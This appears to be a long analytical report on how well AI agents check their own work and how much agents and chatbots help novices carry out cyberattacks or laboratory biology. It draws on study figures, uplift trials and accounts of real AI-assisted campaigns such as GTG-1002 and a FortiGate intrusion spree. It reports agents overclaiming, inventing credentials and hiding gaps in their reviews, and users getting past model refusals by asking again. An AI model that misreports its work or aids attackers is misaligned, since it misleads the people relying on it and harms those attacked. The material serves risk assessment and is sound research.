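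An automatic test can identify which attempts succeeded. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents write programs that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a small piece of software, and they produced more than 40 that worked. The successful run on the hardest task cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents in parallel, which brought the total closer to $150. Heelan therefore expects that the amount of computing an attacker can buy will soon matter more than the number of skilled people they employ. The prediction applies to work that an agent can do without help and whose results a program can check quickly and accurately. Heelan supplied the environment and the check in this experiment, but a novice would need to obtain both or have an agent that could build them correctly.

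Heelan also gives the main reason why retries might not be free. An agent can work on a flaw in private for as long as it likes, but once it enters someone else's network, a wrong action can reveal it and end the whole operation. Detection then belongs in x. With a 30% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the attacker eventually succeeds 86% of the time. Against a harder target, with a 3% chance of success and the same chance of detection, the figure falls to 38%, because the attacker needs more attempts and each one is another chance to be caught. (These rates are invented.)

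Wiz Research and Irregular thought so few repeats would be unlikely to raise an alarm. That is plausible for a handful of attempts on a public website, but their tests measured only whether the agents found the hidden text, not whether a defender would notice. Detection is also less effective against an attacker with many targets. One organisation can lock the attacker out of its network, but they can continue elsewhere unless someone traces the attempts or cuts off their access to the agent.

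Heelan suggests watching a lawful business, the management of companies' live computer systems, for signs that agents can handle work in which some actions can't be undone. An agent doing this job could, for example, delete the main database. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

Cost per success also assumes that the person paying can tell when they have succeeded. In the Wiz and Irregular tests and RAND's hacking challenges, finding a hidden piece of text showed success. Without such a sign, the agents reported weaknesses that weren't there, exaggerated minor findings and had trouble telling useful access from noise. The cyber results that McFadyen and colleagues used have a similar limitation, because the agents learned whether they had completed the task.

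Success in a real network is more gradual, and a novice can misjudge a partial result. They may stop at something worthless because the agent called it important, or discard a valuable finding because they don't recognize it. Anthropic has reported false claims of this kind in a real espionage campaign, according to the same blog essay, which treats them as tolerable for the attackers. Such claims would be a bigger problem for an operator who couldn't tell them from true ones and had only one chance to act on them.

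A person can also help by recognising when further attempts are pointless. Wiz Research and Irregular gave an agent a few leads from a real security incident and asked it to find how the intruder had got in. The agent made about 500 tool calls in about an hour, but it kept to those leads and found nothing. An experienced investigator searched more widely and found the answer in about five minutes.

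## How well agents check their own work, and what better checking changes

The 35% cap for an agent that gets each stage right 90% of the time assumes that nobody corrects its mistakes. The shop owner can't correct them, but the agent may find and fix some itself. In self-verification, an agent produces a complete result, tests it, fixes any faults it finds and tests again before reporting.

At stage six of the migration, for example, the agent loads the orders and counts them in both systems. It sees that the new system has 1,200 fewer, rewrites the loading program to handle the older file format, and counts again. Any of these steps can fail. The agent might compare the new total with its own export file, which left out the same year's orders. It might see the shortfall and carry on, as agents in many failed runs did when they saw contrary evidence. Its repair might not work, or might break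 something else that it doesn't retest.

Agents also recover from some mistakes without recognising them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after it has established which product meets all the requirements. It can recover by moving on with the task. The study therefore records recognition and recovery separately.

### How often agents' checks work

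Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured these steps separately. Agents running on ten models each attempted 89 tasks three times, working by typing commands into a computer. For each run, AI judges identified when the agent first had a complete solution and recorded what its first round of checks showed. Luo and colleagues then recreated the computer's state at that moment and ran the benchmark's official grader to see whether the agent's check had been right.

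| What Luo and colleagues measured | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its complete solution | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Check exposed an error, if the solution was wrong (detection rate) | 61% | 49–72% |
| Agent fixed the solution, if the check correctly exposed an error (repair rate) | 49% | 24–76% |
| Check found no error, if the solution was right | 90% | 87–93% |
| Solution was right, if the check found no error | 52% | 30–67% |

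The agents almost always checked their work, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. But wrong solutions often passed the checks the agents chose.

Stronger models detected a smaller share of their own errors but repaired more of those they detected. The four with the highest final scores, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected 49–58% of their errors, while the other six detected 63–72%. The top four repaired 68–76% of the errors they detected, compared with 24–55% for the rest. Strong models may detect a smaller share because they avoid the mistakes that are easy to detect, and the ones they still make are harder to find.

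The 61% detection rate may overstate what the agents noticed, because the judges counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output of a check, even if the agent missed it at first. The judges also made mistakes. Their individual accuracy ranged from 77% to 87% on 20 runs that people had reviewed, and the study usually used the majority verdict of the three.

However, these figures cover only the first round of checks, and agents often kept working afterwards. On average, 32% of first solutions were right, compared with 57% of final ones. Agents therefore corrected a net 37% of their wrong first solutions, more than the 30% that detection and repair in the first round would explain. For the four strongest models, the net figure was 56–62%.

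### Adding checks to the ten-stage migration

If a is the chance that the agent gets a stage right at the first attempt, and false alarms do no damage, then

chance that a stage ends up right = a + (1 − a) × detection rate × repair rate

If a = 90% and we use the average rates from Luo and colleagues, the agent fixes about 30% of the stages it gets wrong. This raises the success rate from 90% to 93% per stage, and from 35% to 48% for the whole migration.

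| Detection rate | Repair rate | Success per stage | Success for the whole migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | No checking | 90% | 35% |
| 61% | 49% | 93% | 48% |
| 90% | 49% | 94% | 56% |
| 61% | 90% | 95% | 63% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 83% |

The detection and repair rates multiply, so improving one helps less while the other stays low. At today's average rates, an extra percentage point of repair helps slightly more than an extra percentage point of detection.

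Better self-verification also reduces the advantage of having an expert. If the agent doesn't check its work, an expert who catches and fixes 90% of the bad stages raises the success rate by about 55 percentage points. If the agent checks first and the expert fixes 90% of the remaining errors, the advantage falls to about 45 points at agents' current average rates of detection and repair, and to 15 points if both rates reach 90%. The advantage could be even smaller, because errors that survive the agent's checks may also be harder for an expert to find.

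These estimates apply rates from whole tasks to the stages of a different job. Luo and colleagues' agents got only 32% of their first solutions right, and mistakes at stages that usually go well may be easier or harder to detect. The estimates also use only the first round of checks. If the agent eventually fixed 60% of its bad stages, about the net share for the strongest models, the migration would succeed 66% of the time.

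False alarms could reduce the benefit. About 10% of correct solutions failed the agents' checks, and an agent may damage good work by trying to fix it. If it ruined one in five of the good stages it flagged, the migration's success rate would fall from 48% to 40%. The damage may be smaller in practice. When Luo and colleagues later trained models to check their work better, fewer than 2% of those models' runs went from a correct first solution to a wrong final one.

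### Errors that the agent can report

An agent that can't fix an error can at least tell the owner about it, so she knows the work is flawed, but only if the agent detects the error.

The table shows what the detection and repair rates imply for 100 wrong first solutions:

| Model | Not detected | Detected but not repaired | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 53 | 17 |
| Average of ten models | 39 | 31 | 30 |
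| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 17 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 12 | 37 |

(The last row adds up to 99 because of rounding.)

GPT-5.5 repaired more than twice as large a share of its errors as Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. But it had not detected about four-fifths of its remaining errors, compared with about a third for Qwen3.5-9B. Better repair mostly removes errors that the agent could have reported, so a stronger agent may leave the owner with fewer errors overall but a larger share that nobody can warn her about.

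Suppose the shop's agent detects and repairs errors at average rates and reports every error it detects but can't fix. Out of 100 migrations, 48 would be correct, 27 would have at least one reported problem, and 25 would have errors but no reported problems. If the owner kept an untouched copy of the old records, and each attempt was independent of the last, she could discard every migration with a reported problem and try again until the agent reported none. She would then have a correct system 66% of the time.

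Honest reporting would therefore add 18 points, compared with 13 from self-correction in the same example. But this gain depends on the agent noticing what its checks show and then admitting the problem. Agents in OverclaimBench often hid gaps in their own reviews, so there is little reason to count on them to admit problems.

### What a clean check is worth

A clean check is one that finds nothing wrong. In Luo and colleagues' study, a solution that passed was right only 52% of the time, which makes the checks look nearly worthless. But like the value of an agent's claim of success, the figure depends heavily on how often the first attempt is right. If c is the share of right results that pass the check, then

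chance that a clean result is right = a × c / (a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − detection rate))

The following table keeps c at 90% and the detection rate at 61%, so the checker is equally good in every row:

| First attempts that are right | Clean results that are right | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 98% |
| 30% | 50% | 93% |
| 60% | 78% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 40% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 6% |

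Differences between real models follow the same pattern. Qwen3.5-9B got 12% of its first solutions right, and 30% of the solutions that passed its checks were right. Opus 4.8 detected a smaller share of its errors, but it got 49% of its first solutions right, and 67% of those that passed its checks were right.

The cap on uplift can therefore rise without better checking. With detection at 61% and repair at 49%, raising first-attempt accuracy from 90% to 95% per stage increases the whole migration's success rate from 48% to 70%. At 99% per stage, it reaches 93%. Raising first-attempt accuracy to about 97% would help the owner as much as leaving it at 90% and raising both detection and repair to 90%.

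Even if all ten stages pass their checks and each passing result has a 95% chance of being right, all ten results are right only about 62% of the time. An owner who sees ten passed checks might reasonably expect much better odds.

Alarms become less reliable as the agent improves. When 90% of first attempts are right, 60% of alarms are false, because there are many more good results than bad ones to flag. An owner who called an engineer after every alarm would often pay to have correct work checked. She might then start ignoring alarms, including the real ones.

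### Asking the agent how confident it is

The owner might instead ask the agent how likely its work is to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software tasks. After one agent changed the code, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the change and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read and search the code but couldn't run tests.

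| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewers were also poor at telling good changes from bad ones. Their AUROC scores, the measure used earlier for AI judges, ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is random guessing. Agents that estimated the chance of success before work began scored slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.64, although they had less information. The differences were too small to be conclusive, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution may distract the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because a technical name would be hard to find. A reviewer that saw the finished change, which was wrong, estimated 82%.

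Asking agents how confident they were during the work didn't help much either. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by about the same amount in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed. An owner who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore stop many runs that were going to succeed.

Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates when they asked reviewers to look for bugs first. With the ordinary request, reviewers gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of being correct. When they were asked to look for bugs, the share fell to 45%. One reviewer given the ordinary request was 85% confident in a one-line change meant to make a book site return an extra identifier. The reviewer asked to look for bugs found that a later part of the program would leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25%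 chance of being correct.

For GPT, though, looking for bugs lowered the estimates for right and wrong changes almost equally, by 11 and 12 percentage points. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had much the same effect. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for right changes and 18 for wrong ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that looking for bugs helped those two models tell right changes from wrong ones, but neither difference is statistically significant. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, which would hardly matter to the shop owner. She could ask an agent to look for bugs without any technical knowledge, but a high estimate afterwards wouldn't prove that the migration worked.

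Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and asked each for its confidence after it finished a task. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures also improved on 26 customer-service tasks, but not on 165 more open-ended research and web-browsing tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

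Suppose an agent gets 60 migrations in 100 right and says it is 60% confident after every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40 it got wrong. The owner still learns how often the agent succeeds at jobs like hers, which she otherwise wouldn't know, and she can use that to decide whether to accept the risk.

Faulty answer keys can make agents look more overconfident than they are. In the original version of the customer-service test, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so an agent could be confident and correct but still be marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the models' calibration improved.

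### Training agents to check their work

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve checking through training. They let a smaller model produce a complete solution, right or wrong, then had a stronger model take over to test it, repair any faults and test it again. They kept the runs that ended in a correct solution and trained the smaller model to imitate only the stronger model's part.

| Model | Before training | After training on checking | After training on the stronger model's whole runs |
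|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 36.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 49.8% | 45.3% |

A stronger model's whole runs show how to check that model's solutions, but a model trained on them has to check its own, which contain different mistakes. Training on whole runs also lowered all three models' scores on a separate set of software tasks, by between 6 and 26 points. After training on checking alone, the changes in those scores ranged from a drop of about 2 points to a gain of about 4.

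Only part of the gains came from better checking. Averaged over the three models, the share of first solutions that were correct rose by 5.5 points, and the net gain from later checks and repairs grew by about 7 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check may also affect how a model first approaches a problem.

The method requires a stronger model to imitate, so it suits weaker models better than the best ones. All three trained models still scored well below the stronger model's 79%, but a novice using a cheap model would benefit without having to do anything. The trained models wrote more at each turn but needed fewer turns, and on tasks that every version could solve, they processed slightly to substantially less text in total.

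### Using one model to check ten attempts

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) improved checking without a stronger model or retraining. Their system has the same model attempt a task ten times, then check the results against the original files. One check examines points where the attempts disagree, and another looks for errors in what they all agree on. The model then chooses the best attempt and corrects it where it has found evidence of a mistake.

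Suppose nine of ten attempts to load the shop's orders drop those in the older file format, and one loads them correctly. A majority vote would choose the wrong total. VeriHarness would detect the disagreement and check the old records to determine which total was right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of long office and software tasks. It raised average scores over a single attempt by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Opus 4.8. Majority voting on the same ten attempts added less than one point with either model. Giving the model access to the files and asking it to pick the best attempt added about two points.

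Most of the benefit of choosing among attempts came from tasks on which they disagreed. On one set of tasks in banking, law and consulting, choosing among Opus 4.8's attempts added 6.1 points when they disagreed and 0.6 when they agreed. Even when all ten attempts agreed on a point, they were wrong 34% of the time. When attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

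This partly solves the owner's problem with five finished systems, because the agent can do some of the choosing for her. But VeriHarness gained only about 4 points from selection alone, while a perfect selector would have added about 14 to 16. It also needs ten attempts, which would cost roughly $40 at the rate Zhang and colleagues paid (over $100,000 for about 26,000 attempts). That is cheap compared with a lost year of orders, but each attempt needs its own copy of the records.

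The checks also improved when the model worked from written guidance on what tends to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues let the model write its own guidance from tasks that an outside grader had marked as failures. Guidance it wrote from scratch raised scores on two sets of new tasks by 11.0 and 5.7 points compared with no guidance, and raised them more than guidance written by people did. Scores were highest when the model extended the human guidance. The shop owner couldn't supply graded failures herself, but a company that sells migration software could collect them and include the resulting guidance in its product.

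### Small steps and repeated votes

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that checked every step instead of the finished result. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

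MAKER uses a separate agent for each move and gives it only the information needed for that move. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by a fixed number of votes. It discards answers with signs of trouble, such as incorrect formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly. Meyerson and colleagues report that relatively small models without extended reasoning were enough to complete the puzzle without an error.

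If each vote is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then

chance that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. When p is 90%, a lead of two would raise the success rate over the ten stages of the shop's migration from 35% to 88%, and a lead of three to about 99%.

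The shop is unlikely to get results close to these. Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already broken the task into steps, and they don't settle how to do this automatically. The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and the votes must be independent, which they wouldn't be at a stage where the agent always drops the same orders. Voting also requires answers that can be matched with one another. This is easier for the puzzle, where the shortest solution has only one correct next move, than for a customer database, which can be designed in many acceptable ways.

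### Checks that don't rely on the model's judgement

An ordinary program can catch some errors without relying on the model's own understanding, which may be wrong. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks an agent's commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. Its simplest checks, on whether the command was correctly written and whether the tool existed, caught half of the errors with no false alarms.

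The design of the agent's tools also affects whether an error is visible. When Althoubi shifted a file by one line, edits that identified their target by line number silently damaged 99.1% of files. Edits that searched for the text to replace tended to fail with an error, which gave the agent a chance to correct them. A developer can therefore make some silent failures visible without improving the model. But a tool like this wouldn't stop the agent from merging the father and son, because merging two customers is a valid command.

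### When the agent repeats its mistake in the check

An agent that misunderstands something while doing the work can easily misunderstand it again while checking. VeriHarness was designed to look for shared mistakes, and on the banking, law and consulting tasks it never rejected a point that all ten attempts had right. But it missed some shared mistakes. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked an intermediate result that was correct, and the error came later. An agent that recounts the orders in its own export file would also miss the mistake, because the missing year was never in that file.

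Agents also notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials and plausible wrong values in 59%.

Asking a different model won't necessarily fix this. Before any work began, the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed on whether a task would succeed or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. GPT was 23 points more confident in its own changes than in those of other models, while Gemini was more confident in GPT's changes than in its own. All combinations were overconfident. An owner who asked three models whether the migration would work might wrongly take their agreement as strong evidence.

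### Tests that reject good work

An agent can also write a bad test. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that judge other agents' solutions to 222 tasks. They ran each program on right and wrong solutions that the model that wrote it hadn't seen. The programs rejected 79–96% of wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21–70% of right ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67% of right solutions and rejecting 95% of wrong ones.

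Some of the high rejection rates are misleading. In detailed records for nine of the models, 88–96% of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Such a program catches every error, but it doesn't distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones.

An agent's test for a task involving three office items identified them with a list of keywords that left out headphones. The test therefore counted only two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty tests of this kind. In eight cases, the agent had tried its test only on solutions that fitted its mistaken assumption. In the other eight, it had never got a correct solution to pass but submitted the test anyway.

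These tests were too strict, while the agents in Luo and colleagues' study passed 90% of their own right solutions but also 39% of their wrong ones. Both results may arise because an agent that writes both the solution and the test bases them on the same assumptions. Its solution then tends to pass whether or not the assumptions are correct, and its test rejects correct solutions from elsewhere that depart from them.

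Deleting an order from a spare copy would show the shop owner only whether a test is too lenient. To find out whether it is too strict, she could try it on a few records she knows are right but that look unusual, such as a phone number written with spaces. If the test rejects them, she should ask the agent to explain why before it changes good data.

Professional benchmarks contain faulty tests too. Yin and colleagues excluded all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, 35 because the grader counted skipped tests as passes. Luo and colleagues used the official grader of TerminalBench2.1. If that grader has the same fault, some solutions they counted as right were wrong, and their detection and repair figures would change.

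### Checking against the wrong goal

A good test is no help if the agent has misunderstood the task. Suppose the owner asks for one record per customer, and the agent takes this to mean one record for each combination of name and address. It merges the father and son, who share both, then confirms that no two records have the same name and address. The test passes even though two customers now share one record.

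Detection and repair can't make up for an agent misunderstanding the goal, because the formula treats a stage as right if it meets the standard the agent is using. If the agent understands the goal in nine jobs out of ten, the owner's chance of success can't exceed 90%, however well the agent checks its work. With detection and repair both at 90%, and stages initially 90% reliable, her chance falls from 83% to 74%.

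Some results are also hard for an agent to test, such as those that depend on physical materials or on how a particular organisation would respond. Agents that check their own work better will therefore help a malicious novice much more with some goals than with others.

The owner may still be able to catch a mistake about her own shop. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent state what it checked and where, separately from how confident it is. If the agent writes only that no duplicates remain, she has nothing to question, so it should also state the rule it used to merge customer records.

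## What trials and recorded attacks show

The shop owner's chances of success in the earlier examples come from combining separate measurements of how often agents fail, how often they notice, and how much retrying helps. A trial that gives unskilled people AI and a hard task measures the combined effect of these factors and others the calculation omits, such as people getting discouraged. Researchers have run several such trials since 2025, mostly on hacking and laboratory biology, and companies have published accounts of real attackers who used AI.

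### Hacking challenges with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. They attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of challenges. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

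AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole chain. The estimated gains were generally small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, while technical participants' rate was 5 points higher. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as limited evidence that novices gain more. Even if novices do gain more, they may still finish less often than technical participants, who are more likely to finish without AI and so have less room to improve.

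The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks in a chain. So far, this report has used "execution" uplift differently, to mean the gain from having an agent do the work. The trial could reveal little about that gain because the participants used AI as a chatbot.

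Attrition may explain part of the pattern. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and AI raises a novice's chance of completing each one from 60% to 70%. After two steps, 49% of novices with AI remain, compared with 36% of those without it. After all ten, 2.8% and 0.6% remain, a difference that a trial of this size would almost certainly miss. The effect is easy to see only near the start, even though AI helps equally at every step.

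The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those who were refused had to follow up three or more times. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

### The same challenges with an agent

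Claude Code, the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested, solved all of the same challenges in less than an hour each. The human participants had eight hours. The agent ran on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts were plain and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only to work around programs that had frozen.

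Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. They accept that some people would find installing it daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help with that too.

This is strong evidence that execution uplift can be large. But the second study used newer models, an agent instead of a chatbot, and RAND's own researchers instead of recruited participants, so comparing the two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. Giving novices a 2026 chatbot or a 2025 agent would help separate these effects.

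The researchers' presence probably matters least, because they contributed so little. But they knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a frozen program. A novice might have stopped the agent while it was making progress, or given up after a long silence.

The lack of defenders matters more. Nobody was watching the target systems for intruders, so a clumsy attempt only wasted time. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need people who can detect and respond to attacks, and that tests of attackers alone ignore the help AI gives defenders. Tests with defenders would cost much more to run, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

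The most important difference from the shop owner's position is that finding the hidden text in these challenges proves that the attack worked. A novice like the shop owner has no such check. Retries help most when every failure is visible and sets the attacker back little, as in these challenges, which have no defenders.

In at least one of the runs, Sperisen and colleagues also saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. That run doesn't show what the model could have done from the beginning, but it does suggest that a half-repaired system may be easy for the next agent to compromise.

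### Code that runs in a novice's hands

An agent's code is no use to a novice if it doesn't run. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) tested ten models from mid-2025 on eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt, and most of the models wrote functionally complete code.

Che and colleagues then studied 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks. On average, people with AI-generated code got 0.88 of a step further than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. The result was less clear when the researchers calculated the effect for each task separately and combined the eight estimates. By that measure, a randomly chosen participant with the code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without it (confidence interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference.

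Working code therefore helped, but by less than one step on average. A novice with a complete program still has to run it in the right place, understand its output and decide what to do next. The novices may also have had more help than they would have alone, because experts had divided each task into steps and confirmed that each was feasible.

Weaker participants gained the most. Among those who worked both with and without the code, people below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap with the top performers. RAND's result on its easiest chain was in the same direction.

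### Advice at the laboratory bench

The largest trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory found no significant effect on its main measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks modelled on the laboratory work of producing a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than in RAND's trial.

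Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

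As in RAND's trial, AI seemed to help people get started and make progress. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

The AI in this trial only gave advice. Participants had to choose the materials, operate the equipment and do the delicate work by hand, so the result is weak evidence about execution uplift. It does show that good advice may not be enough for physical work. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate the effect of combining AI with laboratory automation.

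They suggest that the effect was small partly because novices couldn't recognise wrong or incomplete answers. Their records of one task, assembling pieces of DNA, are consistent with this. The models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. Presumably a wrong list looked as convincing to them as a right one. But the trial didn't ask participants to tell good answers from bad, so this remains an interpretation.

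The same task suggests that checking may not have been the whole problem. Participants could have samples of their product tested, with results within 24 hours, and could try again as often as they liked, yet few completed the task. A novice can learn from a test that the product is wrong without learning what to do differently, and the adviser they would naturally ask had recommended the wrong materials.

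Participants with AI seem to have grown more cautious about it with experience. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Some of the AI's mistakes were easier to notice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a smaller study from 2025, describes volunteers who became confused when an AI invented details about the laboratory's equipment. They could see that the machine didn't match the AI's description, but they still didn't know how to use it.

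AI had a much larger effect in a study of computer-based biology tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table comparing trials of this kind, which reports that 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models from the same period. The two figures don't contradict each other, because one measures accuracy on computer tasks and the other measures success in the laboratory. A novice can score well on a written task by submitting an answer they don't understand, but in a laboratory one wrong answer can waste several days and spoil the steps that follow.

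None of the four main studies put a novice in charge of an agent on a task whose result the novice couldn't check:

| Study | What the AI did | Who used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Advised, as a chatbot | Novices and technical participants | No clear gain on whole attack chains |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Did the work, as an agent | RAND's researchers | Solved every challenge |
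| Che and colleagues | Wrote code | Novices | 0.88 of a step further on average |
| Hong and colleagues | Advised | Novices | 5.2% success with AI, 6.6% without |

### An espionage campaign with skilled operators

Real attackers use agents on work whose results are hard to check. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

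In its summary, *Disrupting AI espionage*, Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. It reports that people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, making perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign.

In this campaign too, the agent often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

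GTG-1002's operators could manage this obstacle because they were professionals. In one of the report's examples, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent 2–10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. A novice could spend as long reviewing the same results and learn very little from them.

A novice would still discover some of the false claims. Anyone who tries to log in with false details will see that they don't work, though trying them on a well-guarded network may alert the defenders. A novice would find it harder to judge claims about how valuable a document is.

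Anthropic doesn't report how often the agent's claims were false, so this case gives no number to use in the earlier formulas. Outsiders also doubted parts of the account. Security researchers quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that agents couldn't yet complete many-step tasks without human input and weren't much more effective than decades-old hacking tools. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the agent's independence. According to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, others complained that the report gave defenders no technical traces to look for on their own systems.

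Some of these objections are weaker now, because agents in late 2026 complete much longer tasks than those of 2025, as RAND's second study and METR's time horizons both show. The lack of outside evidence is a more lasting problem, because only Anthropic has the full records. But the dispute makes little difference to what the case shows about novices, since nobody claims that a novice ran the operation. By Anthropic's account, skilled people checked the agent's work at a few important points, and the sceptics think they did even more.

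### Six hundred firewalls and a less skilled attacker

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign by a Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently after money, who used at least two commercial AI services. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These devices, which guard the entrance to an organisation's network, had basic security gaps. The attacker then broke further into several organisations' networks and tried to reach their backup systems, which can be a preparation for ransomware, though AWS doesn't report that any followed.

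This attacker did badly against anything difficult. Amazon found notes of repeated failures, and an assessment that one victim's most important systems were "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to an easier target. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker had trouble adapting when a network differed from the plan, and couldn't work out why an attempt had failed.

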